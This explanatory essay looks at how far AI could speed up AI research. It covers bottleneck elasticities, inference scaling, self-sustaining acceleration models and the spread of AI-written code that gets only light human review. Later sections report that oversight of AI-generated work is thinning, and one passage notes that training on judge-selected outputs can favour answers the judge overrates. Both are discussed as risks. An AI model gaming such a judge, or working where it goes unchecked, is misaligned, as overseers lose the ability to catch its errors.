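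The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%. All the generations of tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

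The contrast between 180% and 30% is a little too strong. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software by themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

An elasticity this low would limit the speed-up in the example to about 1.6. But Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. If AI-written code is worth less per line, or if AI tools encourage people to start projects they never meant to release, releases would grow more slowly than the amount of code even without a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the apps' total use during their first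 three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them.

AI research also differs from software releases because it needs experiments as well as people. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. That elasticity matters here because many checks in AI research are experiments, though it isn't quite the one in the formula.

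Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from starting with a human idea, which suggests that cheap trials can replace research judgment more easily than an elasticity of 0.25 implies. But this may hold only for problems that fit into short experiments, and the elasticity may be low for other problems.

### A moderate speed-up or a very large one

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says the speed-up depends on how good AI becomes at checkable work. If AI became very good at only that work, he would expect a moderate speed-up, but then companies would quickly hit another bottleneck. If it became "wildly, wildly superhuman" at that work, he thinks it could speed up AI research massively, for example by finding large improvements through small experiments alone.

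Greenblatt illustrates this with an extreme case in which AI does checkable tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than today at anything else. With s = 0.3, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.6 if σ = 0.25 and about 4,000 if σ = 1. His expectation therefore implies that companies would reorganise research around the cheap work, which would raise s, σ or both. He says progress would probably come through a very different mechanism from today's. An elasticity measured on today's research might not reflect this change, because it describes how people work when checkable work is only somewhat cheaper.

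He also describes a less extreme route, in which people would supply the ideas and AI would carry out large parts of each project. He believes much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast AI engineers with only ordinary research taste could still speed it up a lot. The speed-up would be massive if AI could get more out of expensive experiments than the best human experts do, but that would take research taste as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away.

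Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests that a company could use up to 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a small number of important tasks. Using that much on 100 research problems would take as much compute as 10 million ordinary answers, about 3% of one day's queries in the earlier example of a service with 300 million users. So a company can use a large m on a few tasks long before it has enough compute to do so on all of them. Ord cautions that many methods stop improving well before they use that much compute, and if σ is low, a larger m on the same tasks adds little.

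Ord also considers a second use of inference inside a laboratory, which is to train the next model. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind built in 2017. Its training repeated three steps:

1. A neural network suggested likely moves and estimated who would win.
2. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone.
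3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's moves and the final winner, then ran the search again with the improved network.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the network without any search was about as strong as a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Each round used inference compute to improve the model, which made the next round's inference compute more effective.

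Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models but says this is not at all clear, because progress could stop early or each round could need a much larger model. Go also has an exact check, since the rules decide who has won, and mathematics and programming come close to this. For essays, Ord proposes generating many drafts, editing them and keeping the best as training data, but this relies on a judge, and heavy selection can favour answers that the judge overrates.

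### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives 1.
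- The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimate 6.5.

The unknown second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

They estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have made them about ten times as productive.

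Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a third of research became four times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of 1.3 with σ = 0 and 1.6 with σ = 1, or 2% to 3% per point. These percentages are averages over the whole period, but the newest models probably add more per point than the older ones did. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

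Their model also shows why the exchange rate matters so much here. They derive the second number as γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference. Since the exchange rate is 6.5 × γ, their condition becomes

inference share of research spending × exchange rate > 1

At an exchange rate of 2, inference has to make up more than half of research spending to pass the threshold. At a rate of 1, even a company that spent its whole research budget on inference would only just reach it. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but the statement doesn't show how large it is now. Inference for research also takes chips away from experiments, which limits how far a company would want to raise the share.

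Even if AI progress did begin to speed itself up, the acceleration might not last. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one. Making that stage 100 times as efficient cuts total compute by slightly less than half, and improving it further saves almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speedup like this a "growth spurt". They expect the biggest early gains where checking takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently, and smaller ones in the design of new model architectures. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

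They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in easily checked fields, such as software, games and mathematics, than across the economy. This fits with the view of Villalobos and Atkinson, who doubt that many economically important tasks are easy to check.

### Human review as a scarce check

People still check much of what AI produces. Suppose writing a program change takes nine hours and reviewing it takes one. If AI writes changes 100 times as fast, a change takes 1.09 hours instead of 10, a speed-up of about 9. If only one in three of the AI's changes passes review, each accepted change takes about 3.3 hours, almost all of it review, and the speed-up falls to about 3.

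*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, proposed code changes that it had accepted. By April 2026, developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

Part of that increase would have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Estimates of the average effect of adopting the tools ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The gain was 44% in newer code projects and 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance.

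Review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests in the company roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, the company was merging or rejecting about nine times as many without human review. But the share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

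These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the lighter review was good enough. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. Reversals reflect only faults that someone notices and decides to undo, and they miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Faulty changes may be even harder to notice in AI research, because a bug in an experiment may produce a believable wrong result, whereas a bug in a product often causes a complaint.

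Organisations that develop AI show a less dramatic pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that has held steady since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very active contributors account for much of the gap.

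*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review while leaving people with less hands-on knowledge of it. It could also narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and people who no longer write routine code have more time to review. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

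In the bottleneck formula, replacing human reviewers with automated ones moves review into the share s that AI can speed up. That raises the maximum speed-up, but the gain is real only if the automated reviewer catches the errors that matter. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught some bugs that people had let through, which shows that it can add to human review. This doesn't show how many bugs would get through if it replaced human review.
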